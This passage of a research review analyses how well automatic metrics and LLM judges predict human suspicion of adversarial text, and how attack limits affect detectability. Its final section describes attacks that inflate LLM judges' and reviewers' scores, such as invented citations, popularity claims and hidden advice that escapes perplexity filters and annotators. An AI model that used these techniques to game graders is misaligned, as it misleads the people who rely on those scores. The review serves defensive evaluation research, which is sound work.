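where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. The disagreements among workers on the 315 texts with three ratings imply a reliability of at most about a quarter for a single rating. At a quarter, the noise halves every correlation, and the true value for BERTScore F1 would be about -0.19. If the reliability were only a tenth, the true value would be about -0.30. BERTScore would then account for between 4% and 9% of the variation in suspicion, which is still not much.

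### Perplexity and judgements of naturalness

The table doesn't include perplexity, and no published study seems to have correlated it with readers' suspicion of adversarial texts. The nearest evidence comes from linguistics, where researchers have compared the probabilities language models assign to sentences with people's ratings of how acceptable or natural those sentences are.

*Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports a best correlation of 0.513 between an adjusted probability score and average acceptability ratings, which means the score explains 26% of the variation in the ratings. The model with the lowest perplexity on test data did not produce the scores that followed the ratings most closely, so a more accurate language model does not necessarily predict better what people find acceptable.

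Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, used a design that would fix most of the weaknesses in the suspicion data. They machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into each of four languages and back, which gave 250 sentences of widely varying quality, including the originals. After they removed unreliable workers and outlying scores, each sentence had about 16 ratings of naturalness on a four-point scale. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.25, averaging 16 would raise it to 0.84, and noise in the ratings would then reduce a correlation by only about 8%.

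Models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap, predicted human ratings much better than models that read from left to right. The best model did as well as a simulated human rater. This is encouraging for automatic measures of naturalness, but GPT-2, the usual choice for perplexity limits, is one of the left-to-right models.

The surrounding text also affected the ratings. When workers first read three other sentences, the worst sentences gained 0.45 points on average and the best lost 0.08. Lau and colleagues attribute this shift mainly to the extra mental effort, because it occurred even when the other sentences came from an unrelated article. Workers also rated sentences somewhat higher after relevant text than after random text. An odd sentence may therefore seem less odd in a document than in a survey that shows it alone.

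A fair test for adversarial text would ask raters about suspicion, use a similar range of quality and number of ratings, include unaltered texts, and control for length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones and that punctuation marks can change the score a great deal. If the texts varied in length and punctuation, a correlation between perplexity and suspicion would partly reflect those differences.

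The relationship may not be linear either. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which tried to make machine-written text sound human, the human reference texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, while Mistral-7B's rewrites had a perplexity of 9.03. The paper attributes this gap to the rewrites being too smooth, since real prose is sometimes surprising, but it gives no reader ratings to confirm this. If readers distrust both garbled and unnaturally smooth text, suspicion would be high at both ends of the perplexity scale, and $r$ could be near zero even though perplexity mattered. The usual perplexity limit would catch only the garbled text.

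### Naturalness ratings for whole attacks

Two studies of adversarial text compare fluency scores with human ratings, but only as averages for each attack. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) measured fluency by the length-adjusted change in a text's log-probability under the language model XLNet, which is closely related to perplexity. They scored six attacks automatically, then asked workers how natural the texts from the best three were. They found good agreement between the score and the workers' answers, though they don't give a correlation coefficient.

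The human test excluded three attacks, including DeepFool, which produced incoherent sentences. Against one classifier, DeepFool's strongest version had a fluency score of 0.5, meaning that the language model assigned the altered texts slightly higher probability than the originals. Their BLEU score against the originals was only 2.9 out of 100. The fluency score therefore seems to have failed on some of the texts that readers would have found strangest, and the comparison with workers could not reveal this because it left those texts out.

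Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, give both perplexity and BERTScore. They attacked 100 business reviews with each of four programs and had five people rate the language quality of every altered text from 1 to 5:

| Attack | Words changed | GPT-2 perplexity | BERTScore | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 14.9% | 57.1 | 0.79 | 3.34 |
| TextFooler | 13.5% | 43.7 | 0.78 | 3.36 |
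| BERT-Attack | 4.2% | 31.4 | 0.92 | 3.51 |
| SemAttack | 4.3% | 34.4 | 0.91 | 3.52 |

The two attacks that change few words do better on every measure, so the metrics and the human ratings broadly agree, but large differences in the metrics correspond to small differences in the ratings. The range of BERTScores is much wider here than in the suspicion data, and perplexity nearly doubles from the best attack to the worst. The human ratings differ by less than 0.2 points between attacks, while their standard deviations are between 1.28 and 1.65.

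Wang and colleagues note that SemAttack has the best human rating although BERT-Attack has slightly better scores. They attribute this to SemAttack's use of some typos and dictionary substitutions, which people usually accept but which worsen the scores from GPT-2 and BERT. This is plausible, since the extra "d" in "goodd" raised perplexity, but they did not have people rate those edits separately. The two attacks' human ratings also differ by only 0.011 points, far too little to show that people preferred either one. Tonni and colleagues' workers were less tolerant of typos than this explanation assumes.

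### Agreement about meaning

Similarity measures follow human ratings more closely when people judge meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) changed one to three words in French sentences to make a translation program fail. Two people rated from 0 to 5 how close in meaning each of 900 altered sentences was to its original, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also collected ratings for 1,200 pairs of English translations. They compared both sets of ratings with BLEU, with METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and word stems, and with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters.

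| Correlation with ratings of meaning | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French originals and altered sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF's advantage over METEOR is statistically significant only in French, where a third of the sentences came from an attack that scrambled letters inside words. A measure that compares whole words treats a scrambled word as a complete mismatch, while chrF still counts the letters that match. Its advantage may therefore depend on how many typos the attack makes. chrF also did best among sentences with the same number of changes, so the result doesn't come only from separating lightly altered sentences from heavily altered ones.

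In Michel and colleagues' French data, chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in judgements of meaning. BLEU accounts for 17%, compared with 0.3% of the variation in suspicion in Tonni and colleagues' data. That gap partly reflects Michel and colleagues' more careful ratings and wider range of damage, as well as the difference between meaning and suspicion. Their rating scale shows how the two can differ, since a pair earned 4 out of 5 if the meaning was essentially equal "but some expressions are unnatural", and unnatural expressions make readers suspicious.

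Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. To use 78 as a limit, an attacker would need to know what share of the pairs above 78 people rated 4 or 5, and that share could be much lower.

Xu and colleagues also found that the choice of measure matters when judging whether an attack preserves meaning. In one test, HotFlip's texts had a BLEU score of 80.0 and TextFooler's had 88.5, but their sentence-embedding similarities were much further apart, at 38.1 and 84.1 out of 100. The embedding scores were consistent with the judgments of workers, who considered HotFlip's texts poor paraphrases and TextFooler's acceptable ones. HotFlip changes few words, which keeps BLEU high even when the new words mean something else.

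Natural wording and unchanged meaning are also separate problems in attacks written by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a classifier by replacing words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. Separate groups then rated naturalness and sentiment. In most comparisons, the handmade texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those produced by four attack programs. But only 58% of the successful handmade attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

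### Predictors trained on readers' ratings

Researchers can also train a model on readers' suspicion ratings instead of borrowing a measure from translation research. Tonni and colleagues trained several such models and tested them on the 315 texts that had three ratings, using the middle rating as the correct answer. Their best predictor averages the outputs of a version of BERT, which takes the text as input, and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. The random forest uses 322 numbers, including the share of words changed, the number of grammar errors, the outputs of programs that detect adversarial text, and a suspicion rating from GPT-4.

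The combined predictor reached an $r$ of 0.515, accounting for 27% of the variation, while BERT alone reached 0.396 and the random forest alone 0.456. Comparing these results with BERTScore's -0.094 slightly favors the predictor, because it was tested against the median of three ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the predictor's correlation with them would be about 0.36, still nearly four times as strong as BERTScore's.

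The predictor's accuracy varied greatly between kinds of text. The correlation was 0.50 for unaltered reviews and 0.49 for the typo attack, but 0.37 for TextFooler, 0.22 for GeneticAttack and 0.15 for BAE. With only 63 texts of each kind, the BAE correlation could easily be due to chance. Workers also disagreed most about BAE's texts, which limits how well any predictor could do on them. Their average distance from the middle rating was 0.71, and random ratings would have given about 0.78.

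Predictors seem to do better when the human ratings are less noisy. Tonni and colleagues also trained predictors on the reviews from Morris and colleagues, each of which had ten yes-or-no judgements. Given only the text, BERT reached 0.512 on this set, compared with 0.396 on the five-point ratings, and the best model reached 0.594. The test set contained only 36 reviews, so these figures are imprecise.

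A trained model can also fail badly on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues first tried to measure fluency with a BERT model trained on human judgements of whether sentences are acceptable. It rated incoherent text from one of the attacks as very acceptable, so they switched to language-model probabilities. A suspicion predictor trained on four attacks on film reviews could make similar errors, and an attacker who searches for texts with low predicted suspicion would probably find them.

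### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Asking a large language model how suspicious a text is would be much cheaper than asking people. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their texts from 1 to 5, with three worked examples in the prompt. They concluded from the distribution of its ratings that GPT-4 was better at detecting alterations than at predicting human suspicion. It gave a 4 to a genuine review because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", and a 1 to a review altered by TextFooler that mentioned a "frighteningly plaintive assembly of imagery".

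Detecting altered text is a different task from predicting whether readers will find it suspicious, because readers miss so many alterations. In Tonni and colleagues' data, a detector that always identified computer-altered text correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with the workers' ratings. A good predictor of those ratings would have to give low suspicion scores to the alterations that readers miss and high scores to the genuine reviews that they distrust. The prompt described GPT-4 as an AI trained to detect alterations, rather than instructing it to predict readers' suspicion.

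Adding GPT-4's ratings as an input did not consistently help either. Tonni and colleagues say it improved the results considerably, but compared with the same four language models trained on text alone, the correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.407 for one, barely changed for another and fell for the other two. The method of combining the inputs also changed, which may explain some of the drops. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models might do better with a prompt that asks what ordinary readers would think.

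More recent attack papers use language models as judges with less checking. In their 2026 paper on the LBA attack, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it could fully understand each altered text. They take a "fully understood" answer as a sign that the changes are harder to detect. These are the results for film reviews:

| Attack | Words changed | GPT-2 perplexity | Fully understood by GPT-4o |
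|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0% | 428 | 28.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 344 | 32.8% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 325 | 33.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 304 | 34.5% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 209 | 38.0% |

The attacks rank in the same order in all three columns, and in nearly the same order on the other three datasets. GPT-4o's answers are therefore consistent with perplexity but add little to it, and both may simply reflect how many words the attack changed. Guo and colleagues give no "fully understood" rate for the original reviews, so it is unclear how low 38% is.

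Ten volunteers also labelled the sentiment of altered film reviews. They chose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its long ones. GPT-4o's figures were 66.2% and 91.9%, on texts from a run that allowed the attack fewer queries. The similar figures support using GPT-4o to check validity. The volunteers did not say whether they understood the texts or suspected a computer was involved, so the test can't support the claim about detection.

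Other studies suggest that language models match people best on clear-cut questions. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports 96% agreement on whether an answer states a particular fact. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a model and human annotators reviewed the security of short texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.80 for ten posts and 0.69 for 25 tool descriptions.

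*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) used the language model Qwen3.5 to judge whether generated text was grammatical and made sense, which is closer to judging naturalness. Qwen3.5 matched human labels 80.9% of the time on 100 texts. It agreed with another language model, GPT-5.4, only 73.4% of the time, so the result can depend on which model does the judging.

Suspicion is probably harder to judge than any of these, since people agree about it so little. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) recommends checking a model against people separately for each quality it judges. The paper also distinguishes between ranking whole systems and judging single responses, and a model that does the first well may still misjudge single responses. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's ranking of the five attacks, because an attacker who needs one text to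 pass unnoticed depends on how that text is judged.

Such a check also requires consistent human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. When a language model's ratings differed substantially from theirs, the model was therefore probably wrong. With the existing suspicion ratings, most of which come from a single worker, either the model or the worker could be wrong when there is a similar gap.

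## What happens when the limits are tightened or replaced

The correlations between metrics and suspicion come from texts that attacks produced under fixed limits. They cannot show whether a different limit would have made the attacks less noticeable, because texts with high scores may also differ from the rest in length, subject or the number of words changed. Several groups have tested this more directly by changing the limit, running the attack again and asking people about the results.

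### Limits set from human ratings

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search program but gave it stricter limits, and called the result TFAdjusted. To choose a minimum word similarity, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They compared the answers with the similarity of the word vectors and set the minimum at 0.9. They then tried five minimums for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts at each level. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.

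| Limit | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of swapped words | At least 0.5 | At least 0.9 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | At least 0.878, from the Universal Sentence Encoder | At least 0.98, from a BERT encoder trained on similarity ratings |
| Grammar checker | None | LanguageTool must find no new errors |

The sentence limits use different encoders, so the increase from 0.878 to 0.98 may tighten the limit less than it appears to. The changes together had a large effect. The last three rows of the next table show how often TFAdjusted succeeded when Morris and colleagues removed one of its limits.

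| | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TFAdjusted | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Attack success, TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Attack success, TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
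| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on these three collections, and by 80 and 87 points on two collections of sentence pairs. But the ratings of meaning rose from around "not sure" to around "agree".

Morris and colleagues also repeated their suspicion test on the short film reviews. Workers told the new altered texts from originals with 58.8% accuracy, and TextFooler's with 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. If workers favoured neither answer, those accuracies correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.45 and 1.0. The new texts were therefore less than half as detectable on this scale, but workers could still detect some of them.

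The two tests used different reviews, however, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the limits. TFAdjusted succeeded on only about one review in ten, presumably those where a small change was enough. Of ten random attempts printed in the paper, TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. That one review praised a film's "clever bits", which TextFooler changed to "clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted to "clever traits". "Traits" is clearly the better replacement, so the limits helped here, but the review was also easier to attack because the classifier was only 61% confident about the original, compared with at least 84% for the other nine.

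The word limit accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success, and the grammar check for almost none. Without the word limit, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the long film reviews, slightly more often than TextFooler, so the sentence limit and the grammar check hardly restrained it on these texts. On the short reviews, the same two limits held success to 52.9%. The difference is probably due to length, because a few bad words affect a vector that represents over 200 words less than one that represents 20. A limit on each swapped word doesn't weaken as the text gets longer.

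Human ratings of single-word swaps also support limiting each swap. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), workers rated word pairs from four attacks. The paper concludes that choosing replacements from the 50 or so words BERT ranks as most likely in a gap does not work without a further limit on word similarity, because a word can fit the context and still change the meaning.

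An attack's limits affected its success rate much more than its method of searching for replacements did. Morris and colleagues ran GeneticAttack's search under both sets of limits. Under TFAdjusted's limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's on 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's used about 160 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's limits, both searches succeeded on more than 90%. TextFooler's originally reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its limits were looser, not because its search was better.

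Much of the success reported for such attacks thus depended on loose limits. Some of the attacks TFAdjusted lost may still have been good ones, because strict limits also reject good replacements. Chiang and Lee found that a higher word-vector threshold removes more synonyms with the right sense than wrong forms of the same word. TFAdjusted's best-known success changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which is the kind of change that survives a higher threshold. Chiang and Lee also describe TFAdjusted's output, like that of other attacks, as largely made up of invalid replacements, although they illustrate this with only two texts per attack.

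### A different measure of similarity

If a strict limit rejects good and bad texts together, a better measure might reject fewer good ones. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running TextFooler and TFAdjusted with BERTScore, the Universal Sentence Encoder or their own encoder as the sentence limit. They attacked classifiers of film reviews, Yelp reviews, offensive tweets and hate speech.

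Their encoder averages the vectors from seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled text. This is meant to separate opposites, which BERT tends to place close together, because a classifier trained to tell praise from criticism has to keep "good" and "bad" apart.

Five annotators rated from 1 to 4 whether each altered text kept the original meaning. Herel and colleagues counted a text as acceptable if its average was at least 2.5, and used this to correct the usual success rate:

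$$\text{real success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of successes that keep the meaning}.$$

Herel and colleagues report that up to 70% of the texts the attacks produced should be discarded because they changed the meaning. The real success rate counts only texts that fool the classifier and keep their meaning, so an attack that fools the classifier on 80% of texts but keeps the meaning in only 30% of those would have a real success rate of 24%. With Herel and colleagues' encoder as the limit, the real success rate was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as with the existing encoders.

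This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters as well as the threshold. The advantage may not carry over to other subjects, though, because some of the seven classifiers were trained to judge sentiment, one of them on Yelp reviews, and two of the four tests also concerned sentiment. Annotators judged only meaning, so the experiment can't show whether the new limit made readers less suspicious. An encoder trained to recognise praise could easily accept very strangely worded praise.

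### A limit on predicted suspicion

Tonni and colleagues kept all of TextFooler's limits and also required a predicted suspicion score below 2.5 on the five-point scale. The scores came from the best predictor they had trained on workers' ratings.

They tested it on 23 film reviews, which they selected in several steps:

1. They took TextFooler's altered texts from their test set and kept those with a predicted score above 2.5, which left 61.
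2. They kept the texts for which the new limit produced a version with a lower predicted score, which left 42.
3. They dropped versions whose predicted score was more than 0.2 below that of the untouched original, since an attack is unlikely to make a review look more human than its author did. This left 23.

Five workers compared the two altered versions of each review and chose the one that seemed human-written. The majority chose the new version in 18 cases and TextFooler's in 5. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0106. Other workers rated the texts one at a time, and the mean suspicion score was 2.26 for the new versions and 2.61 for TextFooler's. The difference of 0.35 is about as large as the gap between original and altered texts in the main study.

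The result shows that a limit based on readers' ratings can make some attacks look more natural, but not how often. With 23 pairs, the true rate of preference could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 93%, and this applies only to texts that met the selection conditions. In 19 of the 61 cases, the limit had produced no version with a lower predicted score, so workers never saw a comparison. The selection also left out texts that TextFooler had already altered well, where there was less to gain. There were probably few of these, because if the test set was the one with 63 TextFooler texts, nearly all of them exceeded 2.5.

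The predictor rated the 19 versions dropped in the last step clearly less suspicious than genuine reviews, and Tonni and colleagues considered such scores implausible. So the predictor was probably wrong about nearly half of the 42 apparent improvements. It may also have been wrong about one of the remaining 23. The original review ended with "make chan's action sequences boring". TextFooler changed the last word to "uninspiring", and the new version changed it to "tedium", which breaks the grammar. The predictor gave "tedium" a better score than the original, but workers preferred "uninspiring" by three votes to two.

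### Names, inflections and foreign words

A simpler approach is to forbid changes that look especially odd. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, published in November 2025, Tonni and colleagues studied three kinds of odd change: changed names, words in a form that doesn't fit the sentence, and words from another language. They used customer reviews from Trustpilot and a BERT classifier that predicted whether the reviewer was male or female. TextFooler reduced the classifier's accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%.

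Workers rated 1,800 pairs of original and altered reviews for closeness, where 5 is the worst score. The mean was 2.82, and a quarter of the pairs received a 4 or a 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of change added to the rating when the other two stayed the same:

| Kind of change | Example | Texts | Mean rating | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
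| Changed name | "china" to "porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.52 |
| Wrong form of word | "technical" to "technician" | 598 | 2.84 | 0.01 | -0.09 to 0.11 |
| Foreign word | "bill" to "lois" (French for "laws") | 22 | 2.78 | -0.07 | -0.50 to 0.35 |

Only changed names had a statistically significant effect. For wrong forms, the interval excludes a large effect on closeness, but not on suspicion. For foreign words, 22 texts are too few to exclude an effect as large as that of names.

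Together, the three kinds of change explain 0.4% of the variation in ratings (adjusted R squared = 0.004). This is partly because only 100 of the 1,800 texts have a changed name, so the effect of 0.32 points is noticeable in those texts but adds little to the overall variation. A rule that protects names would therefore prevent some of the worst texts without changing the average rating much.

Tonni and colleagues added rules to TextFooler, one against each kind of change, and tested the new version on the 449 reviews whose altered texts had received a 4 or a 5. When workers rated the new texts, 247 (55%) scored better than the old ones. The average score for the full set fell from 2.82 to 2.54.

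These figures overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the 449 texts for their bad ratings, and most texts had only one rating. Some of those ratings were probably bad luck, so a second worker would often have given the same text a better score. If ratings were unrelated to the texts and simply followed the overall distribution, about 79% of the 449 would have improved on a second rating. Workers agree to some extent, so the real share would be lower, but it could account for much or even all of the 55%. The study needed a control group of old texts rated a second time.

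Another problem with the average of 2.54 is that it could not have been worse than the old texts' average, because the researchers kept the old text wherever the new one didn't score better.

The printed examples suggest that the rules work as intended but still allow other harmful changes to the text. One reviewer had written about importing "dac cables from the us and china". TextFooler changed "cables" to "yarn" and "china" to "porcelain", and workers rated the result 5. The new version kept "china" but changed "cables" to "telegrams" and "i" to "u", and workers rated that result 3. In another review, a "technical salesperson" became a "technical marchand", a French word that the program was supposed to reject.

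### Searching for smaller changes

HydraText, the attack presented in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), searches for a way to fool the classifier with as few changed words as possible. It uses sentence-embedding similarity to choose between versions that are otherwise equal, but doesn't reject altered texts for low similarity. It can also restore an original word if the attack works without that change, whereas older searches mostly kept adding changes until the classifier failed.

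The paper compares HydraText with an attack called PSO, which receives the classifier's confidence, and with GADe, which receives only its answer. These are the results for short film reviews and a BERT classifier:

| Attack | Information used | Success | Words changed | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | Confidence | 84.6% | 11.2% | 0.615 |
| HydraText | Confidence | 86.1% | 10.8% | 0.702 |
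| GADe | Answer only | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.680 |
| HydraText | Answer only | 93.9% | 9.1% | 0.748 |

An attack that optimises two measures should do well on them, so evidence from other measures is more useful. HydraText's search didn't use perplexity, yet its average perplexity on news texts was 219, compared with 387 for PSO. The five film fans who judged the altered reviews gave HydraText a mean naturalness score of 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for PSO and 2.96 for GADe. They also gave the original label to 77.8% of HydraText's reviews, 66.7% of PSO's and 63.0% of GADe's.

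The evidence from human readers is limited. The paper describes a survey of 400 texts, but the exact label percentages are all multiples of 1/27, and no group sizes that would produce them add up to 400. The percentages may come from as few as 27 texts per attack, in which case HydraText would lead PSO by three reviews.

If the gain is real, it came without any loss of attack success, unlike the gain from TFAdjusted. This is because when an attack needs a bad word to succeed, TFAdjusted abandons the attack, while HydraText uses the word unless it finds something better. A more thorough search can avoid unnecessary damage, such as PSO's "a much performance" where HydraText produced "a dependable performance". But it can't guarantee a minimum quality, and by the volunteers' count more than a fifth of HydraText's reviews had lost their original label.

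### How a search finds the errors of its metric

TextFooler's texts all met a similarity limit, yet workers doubted that many of them kept their original meaning. The limit may have been too low. But even a metric that usually matches human judgment can fail on adversarial texts, because they aren't a random sample.

Suppose a metric passes 90% of natural texts and 10% of odd ones. If half of the texts in an ordinary collection are natural, the metric matches human judgment 90% of the time, and 90% of the texts it passes are natural.

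Now let an attack generate 10,000 altered texts. Most random word swaps are bad, so suppose that 1,000 of the texts are natural and 9,000 are odd. The classifier learned from natural text and handles it well, so suppose also that only 2% of the natural texts fool it, compared with 30% of the odd ones. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Natural texts | Odd texts | Odd share |
|---|---|---|---|
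| Generated by the attack | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Also fool the classifier | 20 | 2,700 | 99% |
| Also pass the metric | 18 | 270 | 94% |
| Pass a stricter limit instead | 14 | 27 | 66% |

The metric is as accurate as before on each kind of text, but 94% of the successful attacks are now odd. Although it removed nine out of ten odd texts, the ones it missed still far outnumber the natural ones, because few natural texts fool the classifier. The 90% agreement on ordinary text was correct but was little help in predicting this result.

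The last row shows a hypothetical stricter limit that passes 70% of natural texts and 1% of odd ones. The number of successful attacks falls 86%, from 288 to 41, while the share of odd texts falls from 94% to 66%. TFAdjusted shows a similar pattern. It has far fewer successes and its texts are better, but readers can still partly detect them.

The example assumes that the metric's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. They may coincide, since the metric and the classifier are often both built on BERT or a similar model. If both treat an odd word as normal where a person wouldn't, the odd texts that fool the classifier will pass the metric more often than other odd texts.

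A search that looks for the highest score makes the problem worse. Let a text's score be $m = q + e$, where $q$ is how natural the text really is and $e$ is the metric's error, both measured from their averages. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected error in a text with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m.$$

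When the two variances are equal, half of any unusually good score is error. The more candidates a program tries, the higher its best score and the larger the expected error in it. Tonni and colleagues' 19 implausible versions are probably examples of this, since the search found texts that the predictor rated as more human than genuine reviews.

A metric used as a limit is also a poor measure of whether the limit worked. Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted's texts contained no new grammatical errors, but they counted errors with LanguageTool, and the attack had already discarded every text in which LanguageTool found a new one. In Chiang and Lee's test, LanguageTool missed most of the verb errors they had planted, which suggests that the true number is above zero. The same problem arises when an attack paper sets limits on perplexity and BERTScore and then cites good scores on both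 as evidence of quality.

Optimising against a metric is still useful, because in the formula a higher score brings a higher expected $q$ as long as the metric contains some information about $q$. HydraText's better naturalness ratings fit this, as do the 18 preferred texts in the test of the suspicion limit. But real quality improves less than the score, so only people or a measure that the search didn't use can show how much it has improved.

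### Why tighter limits can help when correlations are weak

Morris and colleagues found that stricter limits made adversarial texts harder to detect, but Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation between BERTScore and suspicion ratings. The results are compatible, partly because the attacks Tonni and colleagues studied had nearly identical average BERTScores, while Morris and colleagues made a much larger change. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share of words changed in short film reviews fell from 18.9% to 11.1%.

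Even when the correlation is weak, a limit can visibly change average suspicion if it rejects nearly everything. If the BERTScores in Tonni and colleagues' data followed a bell curve, the top tenth of texts would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Suspicion falls by about 0.12 points per standard deviation, so keeping only those texts would lower mean suspicion by about 0.21 points, more than half of the 0.37-point gap between altered texts and originals. The attacker would have to discard 90% of successful attacks, a loss close to TFAdjusted's.

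This estimate is probably optimistic, because the average score was already close to the maximum of 1, so no text could score far above it. It also assumes that the higher scores themselves made readers less suspicious, rather than some other feature of those texts. But it shows how a measure that is nearly useless for predicting whether readers will suspect a particular text can still reduce average suspicion across a heavily filtered set.

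Modestly raising the BERTScore limit of 0.85 used in the attacks on automated reviewers would achieve little. Most word-substitution texts in Tonni and colleagues' data would also pass a limit of 0.95, including many that workers found suspicious. The limit would make much difference to readers only if it were high enough to reject most successful attacks.

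## Attacks on large language models checked by both metrics and people

Most of the evidence so far concerns attacks that swap words to fool a classifier. Newer attacks often target large language models that grade text. Some are judges that score other models' answers, and others review scientific papers. The attacker wants a higher score, but a person may also read the text.

Three studies used automatic metrics to measure attacks on large language models (LLMs) and also showed the attacks to people. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on LLM judges, and *Breaking the Reviewer* and Kaneko tested attacks on LLM reviewers. The studies asked people different questions, so their results are not interchangeable.

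| | Judges, 2025 | Reviewers, 2025 | Reviewers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Additions to a finished answer, and hidden advice to the model that writes it | Typos, stray punctuation, word swaps and a change of style | Paraphrased abstracts |
| Automatic measure | Perplexity in a sliding window | BERTScore | BERTScore and perplexity, both as limits |
| People | 16 machine learning experts | 31 graduate students | 3 doctoral students |
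| Tested for suspicion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tested for meaning | No, but for quality | No | Yes |

### A perplexity filter and informed annotators

Alazraki and colleagues had Cohere's Command R+ model grade answers to 160 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Five of the attacks they tested come from earlier research and alter an answer after a model has written it. These attacks pad the answer with redundant sentences, add a statement that most people would give it the top mark, add an invented book citation, pair it with a "polished" second version, or append a fixed four-word phrase.

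For the sixth attack, which is their own, they used the judge's scores to train a small model that writes advice on how to answer each question. The answering model reads this advice before it writes its answer, and the attack doesn't edit the answer afterward. The judge sees only the answer. With the advice, the mean score of the answering model Command R7B rose from 7.29 to 7.93.

The filter used by Alazraki and colleagues computes the perplexity of every run of ten tokens and flags an answer if any run exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of the answers Command R7B gave without an attack. They report the share of attacks the filter missed, which the table converts into the share it flagged. For the human test, 16 annotators labelled 400 answers as attacked or not attacked, reading the answers alongside the questions.

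| Attack | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 5% | 12% |
| Padding | 9% | 49% |
| Statement of popularity | 7% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 12% | 96% |
| "Polished" second version | 34% | 95% |
| Four-word phrase | 96% | 97% |
| Hidden advice | 10% | 14% |

Both the filter and the annotators nearly always detected the four-word phrase and hardly ever detected the hidden advice, but their results differed on all the other attacks. An attacker finds the four-word phrase by trying words one after another for their effect on a judge, so the phrase is unlikely to resemble normal English and its perplexity is high. A statement that most people would give an answer full marks is good English. A person sees at once that it does not belong in the answer, but perplexity only reflects how predictable the words are.

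Alazraki and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks on finished answers have high perplexity is too broad. In their own results, the filter caught one of the five reliably and another about a third of the time. It missed the padded answers and the statements of popularity slightly more often than it missed their own attack. Only the human test clearly distinguished the hidden advice from the other attacks.

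Annotators raised false alarms more often than the filter, so the raw rates slightly overstate how well they did. On padded answers, $d'$, which allows for false alarms, is 1.15 for annotators and 0.30 for the filter. On the hidden advice it is 0.09 for annotators and 0.36 for the filter, but the higher score may not mean that the filter detected something people missed. If the filter scored one answer per question, the difference between its 10% detection rate and its 5% false alarm rate is only eight answers out of 160, which could easily be chance.

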